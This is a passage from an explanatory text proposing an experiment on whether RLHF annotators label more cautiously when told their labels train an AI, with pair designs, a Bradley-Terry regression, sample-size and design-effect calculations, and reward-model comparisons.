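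Two kinds of pairs would help to distinguish annotators who have become more careful from those who merely want the model to be cautious. In the first kind, the less cautious reply should have a fault that an expert has confirmed, like the risk that the friendly ibuprofen reply leaves out. In the second, the cautious reply should include a false warning. Annotators who have become more careful will favor the cautious reply only in the first kind, while those who merely want caution will favor it in both. Each annotator should also mark some individual replies as safe or unsafe, since leniency may not appear in comparisons at all.

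For pairs that turn on taste or values, the researchers could use the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, which in the Bradley-Terry model equals *b* times the reward gap. They would then estimate two numbers, *k* and *w*, from

log-odds in the third group = *k* × log-odds in the first group + *w* × (caution of A − caution of B).

Other people would have to score the replies for caution beforehand. If *k* is above 1 and *w* is near 0, the third group has the same preferences and follows them more reliably. If *w* is above 0, the group puts more weight on caution. In the ibuprofen example, *k* is 1 and *w* is 1.5, so the log-odds fall from 1 to −0.5 (1 × 1 + 1.5 × (−1)).

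The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 50 percent of the first group's choices favor the cautious reply, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55 percent. A difference that small is worth finding, because at a penalty of 0.1 it would multiply the odds of the favored reply by more than 7. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

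(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

labels, or roughly 1,600 to be safe.

This assumes that every label is independent, as if each came from a different person. Labels from one person tend to be alike, because some people favor caution throughout. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If each annotator supplies *m* labels and the correlation is ρ, the researchers need to multiply the number of labels by

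1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

If each annotator gives 50 labels and the correlation between labels from the same annotator is 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. Each group then needs about 5,500 labels from 110 annotators, or 16,500 labels from 330 annotators across the three groups. At 50 cents a label, this would cost about $8,250, a small sum for a company that trains language models.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumed correlation of 0.05, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. If it is 0.1, each group needs about 9,400 labels from nearly 190 people. Hiring more people is a better precaution than asking each person for more labels. If each person gives only 10 labels and the correlation is 0.05, about 2,300 labels from 230 people would be enough for each group.

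Annotators who work for the same vendor may also judge alike, because they share training, schedules and managers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. Splitting each vendor's annotators across all three groups would prevent a difference between vendors from being mistaken for an effect of stakes.

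The researchers would then train a separate reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same language model. Two reward models can differ by chance even if their labels come from similar people, so the researchers should also split the first group at random and train a reward model on each half. All of these models should use the same number of labels. If the models for the first and third groups disagree about new replies much more often than the models for the two halves do, the change in the labels has affected the rewards. To see what users would notice, the researchers could have a language model write 16 replies to each of several hundred new questions and compare the replies that each reward model ranks first.

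At the end, the researchers should ask all annotators what they thought their labels were for. Many in the first group will probably have guessed that they were training an AI, which would shrink the difference between the first two groups. The main analysis should still compare people by what the researchers told them. Those who guessed may have been more attentive or more interested in AI to begin with, and grouping people by their guesses would mix those differences with the effect of what they were told.
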